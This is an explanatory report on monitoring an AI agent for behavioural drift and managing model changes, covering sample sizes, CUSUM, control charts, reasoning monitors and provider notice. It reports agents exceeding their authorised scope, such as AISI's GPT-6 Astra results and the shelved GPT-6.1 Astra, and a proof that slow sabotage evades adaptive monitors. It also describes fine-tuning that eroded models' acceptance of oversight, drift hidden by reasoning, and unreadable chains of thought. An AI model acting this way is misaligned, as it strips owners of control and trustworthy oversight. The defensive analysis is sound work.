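A baseline needs repeated runs because an unchanged model's answers vary from run to run. Nicholson discusses a "variance budget", the amount of variation the user decides in advance to tolerate. It might be 5% either way for generated financial figures, and far more for creative writing. The owner should score what the agent did, such as whether it promised a refund in an email, rather than how it worded the email.

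### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the agent fails at rate p₁ before a change and p₂ after it, and the owner makes n independent runs of each version. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

By convention, researchers often test at 5% significance, so that an unchanged agent causes a false alarm one time in 20, and aim for 80% power, so that the test catches a real change four times in five. To meet both targets, the true difference has to be at least 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Solving for n gives

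n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate, the owner needs 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. The number of runs of each version needed to detect a doubling of a low failure rate is roughly 23.5 divided by the original rate, so a failure that is a hundred times rarer requires a hundred times as many runs.

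| Failure rate before | Failure rate after | Runs needed per version | Time at 200 runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 200 | 1 day |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 4 months |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 235,000 | 3.2 years |
| 0.01% | 1% | 800 | 4 days |

At 80% power, the test misses one real change in five. An owner who worries more about misses than false alarms could aim for 90% power, which raises the number of runs needed from 2,300 to about 3,100.

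### What this means for rare, severe acts

Suppose the agent deletes something vital once in 10,000 runs, and an update doubles the rate. To detect this, the owner would have to observe around 24 deletions by the old version and 47 by the new one. Nobody could do this on a live system. Even in a simulation, it would take 470,000 runs across the two versions, and the model might detect the simulation. So a comparison that finds no difference is very weak evidence that the worst things the agent could do have not become more likely.

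Large jumps are much easier to detect. In AISI's test, completed out-of-scope attacks rose from 6.3% of runs with GPT-5.6 Sol to 29.2% with GPT-6 Astra, and about 40 runs of each model would be enough to detect that difference. The owner can also measure a more common behaviour that tends to precede the severe act. For example, the owner could give the agent an expired credential and leave a stronger token in an unrelated file, as happened at PocketOS, then count how often the agent takes the token. If it does so in 10% of runs, 200 runs per version would usually be enough to detect a doubling of that rate.

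The weakness of this method is that the two behaviours can change separately. A new model might pick up stray tokens as often as the old one but check more carefully before deleting anything, or the reverse.

### Sequential tests

An owner who repeats an ordinary test every week at 5% significance should expect two or three false alarms a year from an agent that never changes. Sequential methods avoid this by accumulating evidence as results arrive. The best known is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page published in 1954. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (2025) writes it as

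Sₜ = max{0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ − μ₀ − δ}

where Zₜ is the score of run t, μ₀ is the normal average and δ is a small allowance. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. While the agent behaves normally, the allowance keeps pulling the total back towards zero. After a lasting change for the worse, small excesses add up until the total reaches a threshold h and sets off the alarm.

A higher threshold, h, gives fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real change. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management*, a 2026 paper on radio interference, summarises the classic finding. If each score is the logarithm of how much more likely a run's result is after the change than before it, false alarms are on average at least about eʰ runs apart, while the delay in detecting a change grows only in proportion to h.

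Suppose the owner runs 100 test tasks a day and wants to know when a 1% failure rate becomes 2%. Each failure then adds 0.69 to the total and each success subtracts 0.01. With an alarm threshold of h = 9.2, false alarms come at least 100 days apart on average, and a real change is detected after roughly 24 days. Raising h to 11.5 increases the average time between false alarms to at least 1,000 days, while detection still takes only about 29 days. The reduction in false alarms is well worth the extra delay, but these figures assume independent runs and known failure rates.

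Adding up evidence over successive tokens seems to help detect changes in a language model's behaviour. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) compared ways of detecting when a model starts making things up partway through a text. At the same false-alarm rate, CUSUM, which accumulates evidence, raised the alarm 4.5 tokens sooner than a rule that waited for one high score. The comparison is fair only at equal rates, because a detector can always be made faster by allowing more false alarms.

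Choosing the threshold is harder in practice than it looks from the formula. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for checking whether clinical risk models treat groups of patients fairly, tried three thresholds on 48 simulated runs. At the middle one, all 27 false alarms came from runs that shared one random seed (the number that starts the simulation's random choices). The paper recommends no default, and advises choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate in advance, calibrating it on data from the place where the model will work, and weighing the consequences of a late alarm against the effort of reviewing a false one.

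A rule tuned on one model may also fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed two alarm rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to long dialogues with Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. One rule, CUSUM, caught the planned drift in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama and 1 of 18 with Gemma. The other, a simpler threshold rule, caught 11 and 16 but also raised alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues with no planned drift. In another part of the study, the models' performance declined from the first turn, so any baseline taken from those dialogues already included some of the decline. The firm's owner could make a similar mistake by taking a baseline from an agent with months of saved notes.

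### Fixed and moving baselines

The owner also has to decide whether to update the baseline. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this with a simulated group of five agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time, so the agents had to keep learning. A control chart raised an alarm when a summary of the group's behaviour moved too far from its past average.

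When Helm and colleagues fixed that average after an early calibration period, the chart repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning. An average over the latest 200 rounds avoided most of these alarms. Helm and colleagues then made one agent start giving a planted phrase instead of real answers. The chart with the moving average clearly detected this when the agent switched over 10 rounds. When the switch took 800 rounds, the limits moved with the behaviour and the chart raised few alarms, although the other agents ended up less accurate. They prove that a slow enough saboteur can evade any adaptive chart of this kind, up to a limit set by the system, and conjecture that every monitor faces the same trade-off.

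The small firm has an easier problem, because the right response to an old test email mostly stays the same. The owner can therefore keep the original baseline and compare new results with it as well as with last month's. If the failure rate starts at 1% and grows by a tenth every month, detecting the first month's rise would take about 163,000 runs per version. After a year the rate has roughly tripled, and about 700 runs would be enough to detect the difference from the original baseline.

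### The disposition-drift instrument

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, tries to measure this kind of change in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. A disposition here is a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting being shut down. Kaplan checks his test's error before relying on its results.

The test has two sets of 30 questions, each written in six ways. One set covers self-interest (whether the model declines resources or powers it doesn't need), and the other covers acceptance of human oversight. Another 35 questions ask for something harmful. A separate language model classifies each answer as aligned or not. Kaplan counts the 30 questions as the independent units because answers to the six versions of a question tend to agree. In his data, this correlation made the variance of a comparison up to three times what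 it would be if the answers were independent. If the variance were also three times as large for the firm's test tasks, the 2,300 runs above would rise to about 7,000.

Kaplan asked each version of a model every question in two separate rounds to measure how much the readings vary when nothing has changed. The two readings for self-interest typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 versions, as expected by chance. When the classifier scored 600 answers again, it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers, so adding questions improves precision much more than using a better classifier does.

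He then created drift on purpose by fine-tuning (further training) two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. He varied the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each resulting model with the same model fine-tuned only on correct answers, because fine-tuning on harmless data can also change a model.

In a preliminary run, Kaplan combined seven dispositions into one score. Training Qwen on only harmful answers moved this score by 2.6 points, which was within the noise. But the aligned share of answers on self-interest fell by about 18 points, and acceptance of oversight fell by about 16, although the second result was borderline. The other five dispositions had diluted these changes in the combined score. Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two dispositions that had moved, and the aligned share on self-interest fell by 12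 points on those. This is a reason for the firm to report refunds, deployments and credential handling separately, since a single pass rate could stay level while one of them got much worse.

Letting Qwen reason in writing before it answered hid most of the drift. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned answers on self-interest.

| Harmful share of the training answers | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
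|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

When 75% of the training was harmful, the model's answers changed enormously if it didn't reason first, but looked unchanged if it did. Measurements of its internal activity and its answers without reasoning both shifted with the amount of harmful training. At the 75% level, even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off mid-thought, removed about four fifths of the change in its answers. Meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, also seemed to remove some of it, though this result is less certain.

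Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, and that reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. Whatever the cause, operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money. An owner who tests the agent with long reasoning and then runs it with less has tested a different configuration from the one in use.

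The owner can't tell from the study how large the effect would be in the firm's agent. Both models are tiny by current standards, the drift came from deliberate fine-tuning, and the questions were in chat form, with no tools. Kaplan didn't test any provider's update. Two AI judges also rated the questions about 6 out of 7 for looking like a test, and the method would fail on a model that hides its drift from tests on purpose. Readings of the same model on different servers varied by up to about 3 points, which matters to anyone whose provider controls the servers.

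### Monitoring the agent's real work

A fixed task set covers only the situations the owner thought to include, so the owner should also watch the agent's real work. Intrusion detection software often looks for actions that are unusual for an account. It may miss a harmful act by an agent that shares the owner's authority, because the act comes from the owner's account and computer and may be the kind of thing the owner does every week.

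The monitor therefore needs a record of which actions were the agent's, which separate credentials can provide. Suppose half the entries in a log are the agent's and half are the owner's, and 1% of each are mistakes. If the agent's mistake rate doubles, the rate for the whole log rises only to 1.5%. Detecting that rise takes about 7,700 entries from before the change and as many from after it. If the owner can pick out the agent's entries, about 2,300 of them from each period are enough.

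The monitor also needs the owner's request, because the same deletion can be routine after one request and alarming after another. So the log should keep the request next to the actions that followed, along with the model name and settings at the time. A person or model still has to judge whether the actions matched the request, and will make mistakes.

Some warning signs take less judgement to count. Xie lists users' corrections as one possible score, and the owner could also count how often the cloud provider refuses a request because the agent's token doesn't allow it. These refusals do the firm little harm, and a sudden rise suggests the agent has changed or met a new situation. Corrections are less reliable, since they may become rarer simply because the owner has stopped checking.

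There is little official guidance on this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports for NIST on three workshops held in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six kinds: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The firm's problem falls mainly under functionality (whether the system still works as intended) and security.

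The report lists difficulties but doesn't prescribe methods. Participants wanted to know how to set baselines and how far a system should deviate from them before somebody acts. They also found drift hard to detect, and the correct answers needed for comparison are often late, expensive or missing. Rao and colleagues also note that identifiers for agents are immature, logs are scattered across systems, and usage records often don't show what the user intended. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly.

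Another open question in the report is how often to monitor, and whether to do it on a schedule or in response to events. The small firm probably needs both, with tests after updates it knows about and scheduled tests to catch changes the provider makes without notice. Monitoring can also invade customers' privacy.

Xie suggests responding to an alarm with measures such as a human review, a return to a fallback, or the suspension of one feature. She adds that guarantees based on the old behaviour may also have to be suspended and rebuilt from new data. For the firm, these guarantees would include the failure rates in the owner's assurance case.

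### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

A person or a second model can also monitor an agent by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. This can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out, but only if the text is readable and means what it appears to mean.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study why this text can move away from ordinary language. A mild case is the jargon of recent Claude models. In a more extreme case, GPT-5's reasoning included the line "Ear illusions" during an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models.

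The paper compares two ways of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate examples that include the reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR), it earns a reward for a correct final answer, whatever it wrote on the way. Sullivan and Koller define the language drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E[D(P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x))]

Here P is the distribution of human reasoning and answers, x is a prompt, and E is the average over prompts. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to what a human would write. They prove three results:

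- Under RLVR there is no upper limit to the drift, because the reasoning can change without lowering the reward.
- Under supervised fine-tuning there is a finite limit, because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples.
- For any cap on the drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward.

The third result is the most worrying because it seems to mean that readable reasoning must reduce performance, but it would be easy to read too much into it.

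Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in the proof can come entirely from the answers, as when a model always answers correctly and people don't, and that the theorem doesn't establish how much a given cap would reduce reward. They do cite one practical example, in which DeepSeek's researchers made a model's reasoning more readable by penalising it for mixing languages, and its performance fell.

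Sullivan and Koller trained three small models (Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on school mathematics problems, five times with each method. They cut off each chain of thought at ten points and asked other models to guess the final answer from the remaining part, without seeing the problem. Reasoning from the Llama and Gemma models was harder to follow after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, even between versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen.

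They think this is because Qwen could already do many of the problems. About two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after giving an answer, whereas Llama and Gemma had to learn something new. If so, language drift is most likely when developers train models on tasks they couldn't do before. Three small models and one set of problems are slim evidence for that, and the experiments don't test the third theorem.

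Models from separate RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma also had more trouble following each other's reasoning than models from supervised fine-tuning runs did. A monitor built from a sibling of the agent's model may therefore be no better at following the agent's reasoning.

A monitor that can't follow the agent's reasoning raises no alarm, which looks the same to the owner as good behaviour. Planting a few known bad plans after each model change would show whether the monitor still catches them. A check that reads only the agent's tool calls, like the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, doesn't depend on readable reasoning.

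Readable reasoning can also fail to reveal drift. In Kaplan's study, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers produced aligned reasoning about 95% of the time, close to the 97% for the model trained on correct advice. A monitor reading that reasoning would have found very little wrong, yet the model's answers changed by 30 points when the reasoning was switched off.

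## Managing changes to an agent that already holds authority

Suppose the owner of the small firm changes the model name in the agent's configuration file. The new model can immediately answer customers, deploy code and restart the product, because the mail provider, the code host and the cloud provider check the agent's tokens, not which model is using them. Nobody has decided that the new model should have this authority. The owner granted it after watching the old model work for months, and that record may be a poor guide to how the new model will behave. The same thing happens when the model's provider changes the model, except that the owner may not know.

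### Evidence anchoring

Facchini proposes a theory, called evidence anchoring, of how long an audit of a model can serve as evidence. In this theory, that depends partly on whether the tested property is specific to one model or shared by a whole class of models. For example, models might share a flaw because developers train them on similar data. It also depends on whether the organisation that is responsible for the system controls changes to the model.

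A firm that runs a downloaded model on its own computers decides when that model changes, so its evidence stays good until the firm itself acts. But most firms rent a model from a provider. For a rented model and a property that the whole class shares, Facchini makes four claims:

- The property persists when the provider changes the model.
- The evidence expires anyway, because it describes one model on one date.
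- Neither the firm nor a regulator can tell from the evidence or the model's answers when this happens, and no provider has to announce it.
- A firm that relies on the audit therefore answers for a model it doesn't control, using evidence about a model that may be gone.

Facchini's measurements fit the first two claims, since every successor model favoured the same founders as its predecessor but by a different amount. This supports the theory less strongly than a successful prediction would, because Facchini developed it after the first two of the three rounds of tests. The studies cover only rented models and a shared property, so the rest of the theory is untested.

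The theory can still help the owner sort the evidence by whether it applies after a change of model. Language models in general sometimes follow instructions hidden in emails, so the reason for using a narrow cloud token still holds whichever model the agent runs on. A model's perfect score in a prompt-injection test no longer applies once the provider replaces that model. A check that the token can't delete a database remains valid because it doesn't depend on the model. Tendencies such as conceding too easily on refunds are harder to sort, because the owner has to test several models to find out whether all of them have the tendency or only one.

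Facchini suggests two remedies. An auditor could test a property across a provider's successive models, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. Or providers could be required to give notice of changes, keep fixed versions stable and identify in every response the model that produced it. A small firm can do a little of this testing itself by running its test tasks on two or three models, but it can't impose those requirements on providers.

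### Notice periods and contracts

To find out what providers promise, Facchini coded 43 passages from the public documents of five model developers and Together AI, which hosts other developers' models. The table shows the notice each company says it gives for models in general use, excluding previews and special variants.

| Company | Stated notice before a model is withdrawn | What happened to a model in the audit |
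|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | GPT-4.1: 3 months' notice |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months' notice |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: in service, with retirement no earlier than September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is documented |
| Google | None | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3½ months' notice |

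Facchini could compare the stated notice period with the actual notice in two cases, and both companies gave half the stated notice. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1.

The contracts offer even less protection. None guarantees that a particular model will stay the same, and all let the company change or discontinue the service. A customer can leave but can't insist on keeping the model it tested. Anthropic's 60 days' notice appears in its documentation but not in its commercial terms, so it could change the notice period at any time. Mistral's terms promise reasonable notice before it discontinues a service but don't specify a number of days.

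One person coded the passages, with help from a language model. Enterprise contracts, which a small firm is unlikely to get, may be better than the public ones. Notice periods cover only withdrawals. When a provider changes how it serves a model, it usually publishes no date for the change.

### Replacing the model behind the firm's agent

Suppose the provider announces that the agent's model will shut down in three months, and the owner chooses a successor. The owner should first list everything that affects the agent's behaviour: the model, the harness, the prompt, the tools, the saved notes, the settings, and any second model that summarises long sessions or reviews actions. The owner should also list each permission with the evidence for granting it.

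| Permission | Why the owner granted it | Does the reason survive a new model? |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to existing customers | Four months of replies that needed few corrections | No, because the old model wrote them |
| Deploy changes that pass the tests | The tests had caught most of the agent's faults | Partly, because the new model may make different ones |
| Restart the product | A restart takes a minute and loses no data | Mostly, though the new model may choose worse moments |
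| Add backups but not delete them | The owner tried to delete one with the agent's token and failed | Yes |

The inventory will miss whatever the owner doesn't know about, such as an old key in an environment variable or a supplier's tool that uses its own model.

Next, the owner pins the new model's version and turns off automatic updates to the harness. Otherwise the owner might test one agent and deploy another. Four of the six companies in Facchini's study also offer aliases, general names that they redirect to newer models over time. Facchini advises recording which model answered each request and saving the exact prompts and scoring rules used in tests, so that nobody mistakes a change in the test for a change in the model.

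A pinned version can still become unavailable. Anthropic's Fable line was unavailable from 12 June to 1 July 2026, so a firm that depended on it would have had no agent for almost three weeks. Pinning also preserves a model's weaknesses. An attacker who finds an email that works against the pinned version can keep using that email until the owner switches to another version.

Regression tests repeat old tests after a change to check that what used to work still does. The owner can run the saved emails and bug reports through the new model and compare its failures with the old model's. Brennan and Cheong recommend adding pressure to such tests by having the user push back on a correct answer, flatter the agent or express distress. Each scenario also needs a calm version, so that the owner can measure how far pressure changes the agent's behaviour. For example, one test customer could ask once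 for a refund that the firm's policy doesn't allow, and another could make the same request and then insist. Brennan and Cheong add that consistent behaviour can still vary with context, so the new model shouldn't fail a test just because it writes more gently to a grieving customer.

The owner should also test the controls. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating business agents, recommends replaying an action after the authority, evidence or policy behind it has changed. For example, the owner could resubmit last month's deployment with a token that only allows proposals, and confirm that the code host refuses it. One attempt is enough, because the owner already knows the correct result.

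Tests of the model itself are much slower, at about 12 days of runs to detect a doubling of a 1% failure rate.

The new model then gets a trial with reduced authority. Its tokens let it read mail, save drafts and propose code changes, while the old model goes on doing the job. Shajari compares this to a new employee who starts with supervised and reversible work, and gives some sensible advice for the promotion that follows:

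- The evidence should come from records that the agent can't alter, not from its own account of its work.
- Each permission should depend on evidence for that permission, because skill at analysis doesn't establish that an agent can act alone.
- It may be appropriate to withdraw authority faster than one grants it.

Shajari hasn't tested this kind of promotion and points out that success in simulated trading may not carry over to a live market, where an order can move the price or be only partly filled. The firm's trial has a similar gap. Customers can't reply to drafts the owner never sends, so the trial won't show how the agent handles an angry customer's third message.

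A staged release closes part of this gap by giving the new model real authority over a small share of the work. Suppose one in 100 of its actions does damage and the owner takes a week to notice the first case. At 200 actions a day, a complete switch would cause about 14 more harmful actions in that week. If the new model handled a tenth of the work, there would be one or two. But the first harmful action would take ten times as long to appear, on average, so a short stage with no failures is weak evidence that the model is safe. The stage also has to include difficult customers, or the new model will look better than it is.

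If the new model does badly, the owner needs to be able to restore the old one, along with its prompt and saved notes. Otherwise, if the new model has noted that small refunds need no approval, the old model will read that note and may act on it. Rolling back also can't undo what the agent has already done outside the firm, such as sending an email or leaking a customer list. The owner should therefore allow the new model to take irreversible actions last, and keep approving each one for a while.

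Rollback becomes impossible once the provider shuts down the old model, so the whole procedure has to fit inside the notice period. OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT-4.1. After 12 days of tests, a two-week trial and a four-week staged release, the owner would have about 38 days left to roll back. With two or three weeks' notice, the tests alone would take up most of it, and with three days' notice almost none of the procedure would fit. The owner should therefore keep a second model tested in advance, or be ready to do the agent's work by hand.

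The last step is re-authorisation, in which the owner decides again what the new model may do. The easiest way to ensure this is to have the agent's tokens expire no later than the old model's shutdown, so that the agent loses its authority if the owner forgets. This works only where services offer tokens that expire, and an owner whose agent has just stopped working may renew everything without much thought. Facchini recommends a new audit after every withdrawal notice or redirect, but the owner must still rely on scheduled tests to catch unannounced changes.

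### Urgent fixes

A procedure that takes weeks can't apply to every update. OpenClaw has released a new version about every two days, and some updates close security holes. An owner who tests a security update for two weeks leaves the agent exposed to a known attack.

The owner could install the fix at once and limit the agent to reading and drafting. The owner could then run a short set of tests for the worst failures before restoring the other permissions over the next few days. This seems better than waiting, at least when the hole would let a stranger control the agent, because attackers may already know about the hole, whereas a harmful change in behaviour is only a possibility.

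This approach works less well when a release combines the fix with thousands of other changes, as large OpenClaw releases can, because a short test covers few of them. It can also go wrong if the product crashes that night and the agent no longer has permission to restart the product.

### Authority that depends on current evidence

This procedure depends on the owner remembering to start it. Shajari's Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA) would instead have software recalculate an agent's authority whenever something relevant changes. It works like this:

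1. The system stores evidence about the agent, along with the conditions under which each item holds, such as a particular model version.
2. It counts only the items that are both valid and applicable to the agent as it is now. If Eₜ is all the evidence at time t and Xₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, the evidence that counts is {e ∈ Eₜ : Valid(e, t) ∧ Applicable(e, Xₜ)}.
3. This evidence supports claims, such as "the agent handles refunds reliably".
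4. A policy turns the supported claims into the agent's effective authority, which is what it may do now. This can never exceed a ceiling that the operator has set.
5. When the effective authority changes, the system adds one to a counter called the epoch. Each approval carries the epoch in which the system granted it, and an enforcement point rejects any approval whose epoch is out of date.

Shajari illustrates the epoch with a trading agent. The system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order goes out, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The order is now invalid and needs new approval under the lower limit. A system that reacted only to edited policies or revoked permissions might still carry out the order, because nobody had edited or revoked anything.

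Shajari tested ACCA in a simulated trading program. In one test, the market moved into conditions that the agent's evaluation had not covered, while its model, prompt and credentials stayed the same. The agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 per order, and it lost the right to trade live until the market returned to normal. The operator's ceiling was $30,000 throughout. Under a more tolerant policy, the agent could still trade live up to $5,000 in the same conditions. Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, while changing a dashboard's colour theme rightly had no effect. In another test, an order approved under epoch 1 arrived after the change to epoch 2, and the software rejected it before it reached the simulated broker. This test had no queue, so the example with epochs 41 and 42 is only an illustration.

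These tests show that the software follows its rules, but they reveal little about how well it would protect a real firm. Shajari designed the framework, the program and the tests, and fed each change directly into the system. In a real deployment, a firm would have to detect each change before the epoch could advance. So ACCA could help when the owner replaces the model, but not when the provider quietly changes how it serves the same one. Someone also has to record what each piece of evidence depends on. If a condition is missing from that record, nothing happens when it changes.

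A real cloud provider wouldn't know about the firm's epochs, so it could still carry out a request if the agent's authority changed just after the firm's check. An attacker could also plant signs of bad behaviour to make the system repeatedly cut the agent's authority, which would stop the agent's legitimate work.

### Runtime assurance contracts

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a runtime assurance contract that determines whether a particular action may go ahead, whereas ACCA calculates how much authority an agent has at a given time. The contract lists mandatory conditions, called gates, and the action proceeds only if all of them pass. A gate with an unknown result counts as failed. For a deployment at the small firm, the gates might be that the running model is the one the owner tested, that a recent backup exists, and that the owner has approved the change. If the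 backup were missing, the deployment couldn't go ahead, however good the test record.

An approval lapses if the context, the rules, the component, the input or the output changes before the action. If the agent edits the code after the owner approves a deployment, it has to ask again. If no qualified reviewer is available in time, the action waits or stops. This is much stricter than AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, where an automated reply told the agent to use its best judgement.

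The obvious alternative is to add up warning signs and refuse an action when the total is too high:

refuse if Σ wᵢmᵢ ≥ τ

where mᵢ measures a warning sign, wᵢ is its weight and τ is the threshold. Zabolotnii found an example in a vendor's documentation that quarantines a message when the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85% likely to be asking for credentials scores only 0.38 if there are no other warning signs, so it gets through. Zabolotnii proves that, for yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, this rule makes the same decisions as a set of gates exactly when τ is no larger than the smallest weight. In other words, the two agree only when any single warning is enough for a refusal.

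Zabolotnii tested both rules on 174 constructed cases of coding agents changing files, half of which contained a fault. With the vendor's weights, the scoring rule let through 80 of the 87 faulty changes. The gates let through none, but only after Zabolotnii had fixed gaps that the same cases had revealed. A model from another company then wrote new cases without access to the gates, and the gates let through 35 of 79 faulty changes. A well-tuned scoring rule let through the same 35. Some of those cases were debatable, and Zabolotnii counts 16 of 62 as real misses. Neither rule can stop a fault that no detector recognises, so a contract wouldn't keep the firm's agent from dropping a digit from every invoice unless someone had written a check for it.

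In a further test, the contract made the right decision on all 72 attempted actions in a simulated approval process, but so did ordinary software that tracked the same versions and approvals. The record-keeping does seem to matter, because a simpler version that treated checks and approvals as still valid after later changes made only 13 correct decisions in 18 hand-written sequences. A small firm could get much of this benefit from a code host that cancels an approval whenever the code changes.

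### What the rules require when a system changes

Few legal rules cover an agent that answers email and fixes code, so the firm probably has no specific duty to reassess its agent after a change. The firm could have such a duty if its product screened job applicants or were part of a medical device.

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that is substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment (the check that it meets the Act's requirements). A substantial modification is a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

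These duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Whether a new underlying model counts as a substantial modification depends on what the provider of the whole system planned for and what the new model changes. If the system is high-risk, the provider must also monitor it throughout its life. But Facchini points out that the model's developer controls the model, and that the Act doesn't seem to set a notice period for changing it. The provider could therefore have to respond to a change that nobody was required to tell it about.

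The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get some changes authorised in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This resembles the small firm's procedure, with the tests and limits agreed beforehand. Such a plan would be hard to write for a rented model, because the maker would have to describe a change that the provider hasn't yet designed.

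US bank regulators set out the classic approach to model risk in their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. They asked banks to validate models before use, monitor them, and validate them again after material changes. This included models bought from outside. The regulators revised the guidance in April 2026, and the new version appears to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, the banks with the most experience of managing model changes have no specific guidance on applying that experience to agents, although they can still use the same principles.

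Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. Facchini notes that this assumes the tool behaves much the same all year. But most of the models in Facchini's first audit were gone within a year, so an employer could have a valid audit of a model that no longer exists.

Facchini would tie new audits to changes in the model instead of a fixed interval. This would be better for announced replacements, but it fails when nobody outside the provider knows about a change. A yearly audit would eventually catch some of these changes, so it seems best to require both.

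### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Since neither contracts nor these rules guarantee much notice, operators depend partly on developers' pre-release tests. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. AISI and OpenAI had reached conflicting results about the same behaviour in GPT-6 Astra.

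A developer's release gate can stop a harmful change before it reaches anyone. If the small firm's agent had been running on GPT-6 Astra, it would have stayed on the model the owner had tested, and the owner wouldn't have had to detect anything.

But the gate works only if the developer tests for the right behaviour and acts on the result. OpenAI did neither before it released the flattering update to GPT-4o. A developer also can't test a model in every customer's harness, with every customer's credentials. GPT-6.1 Astra might have passed OpenAI's tests and still gone beyond its scope in the small firm's repository. An owner who had set the agent to switch automatically to the newest model would have given Astra the cloud token on its release day.
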